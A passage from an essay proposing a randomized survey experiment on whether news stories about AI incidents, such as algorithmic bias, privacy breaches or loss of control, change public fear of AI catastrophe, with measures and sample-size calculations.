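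A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found a steeper decline. Conversations with AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining effect could be due to chance. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

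These were conversations that answered each person's objections. A headline is a much weaker form of persuasion, so its initial effect is probably smaller. That effect may fade at a different rate, though, because a real incident can return to the news and remind people of what they felt. An experiment in which participants read a story only once doesn't capture the effect of those reminders.

### The missing experiment

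Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares different kinds of AI incident, measures fear of catastrophe separately from general concern about AI, and follows up with the same people later, although running one wouldn't be technically difficult.

Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- a story about a biased algorithm, such as the Dutch system that scored benefit applications
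- a story about a privacy breach, such as Cambridge Analytica
- a story about loss of control, such as the break-in at Hugging Face
- no story about AI.

The last group should still read something of the same length, so that the groups differ only in what they read about. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly had one comparison group use the same AI tool for an unrelated scenario, such as sounds turning into colours. Each kind of incident should also have several stories, with each participant reading one at random. Otherwise a strong result for loss of control might only show that its story was better written.

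*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) compared participants who read a description of a use of AI with participants who read the same description followed by an account of how it failed. The study asked about awareness of failures and who should deal with them. Following the same pairs of stories with questions about extinction would separate the effect of the failure from the effect of mentioning AI.

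Participants would then answer four kinds of question, in random order and mixed with questions about other subjects so that the purpose wasn't obvious.

| Measure | Example of a question | What a rise would show |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century? | The story made catastrophe seem more probable |
| Worry | How worried are you about that? | The story made people more afraid of it |
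| Priority | What is the most important problem facing the country? | AI came to mind without a prompt |
| Perceived concern of others | Out of 100 people, how many worry that AI could cause human extinction? | People thought more of their fellow citizens were worried |

Anyone who named AI as the most important problem would also have to say why, because a person who had just read about Cambridge Analytica might be thinking only of privacy. A question about an unrelated danger, such as an earthquake, would show whether the stories had simply made people gloomier about everything.

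The researchers would ask the same questions again a month later. Participants in every group would have seen plenty of other AI news by then, so any remaining difference between groups would still come from the stories.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

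n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d².

Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe changed ratings of AI's capability to cause it by roughly 0.2 in June. A story about bias would presumably change those ratings less. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group, or 6,300 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

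The later survey is expensive because it needs a large sample. If 40% of an effect of 0.1 remained after a month, detecting the remaining 0.04 would take about 9,800 people per group. Researchers could roughly halve that number by asking everyone the same questions a week or two before the stories and comparing each person's answers before and after, provided that answers were fairly stable (a correlation of about 0.7). A smaller study could still detect a large lasting effect, but if it found nothing after a month, it could not rule out a small one.

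Half the people who read about bias could also read a paragraph explaining how the same flaws might lead to loss of control in a more powerful system. If only that group became more worried about extinction, the explanation, rather than the incident, would have caused the increase.

The other addition would test whether a story can work as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's strict sense. Someone who reads a story alone on a screen learns nothing about what other people know, so researchers could tell half of each group, truthfully, that millions of people had seen the same story. The story would have worked as an alarm if those participants became more willing than the rest to sign a public petition under their own names, but no more convinced of the danger.
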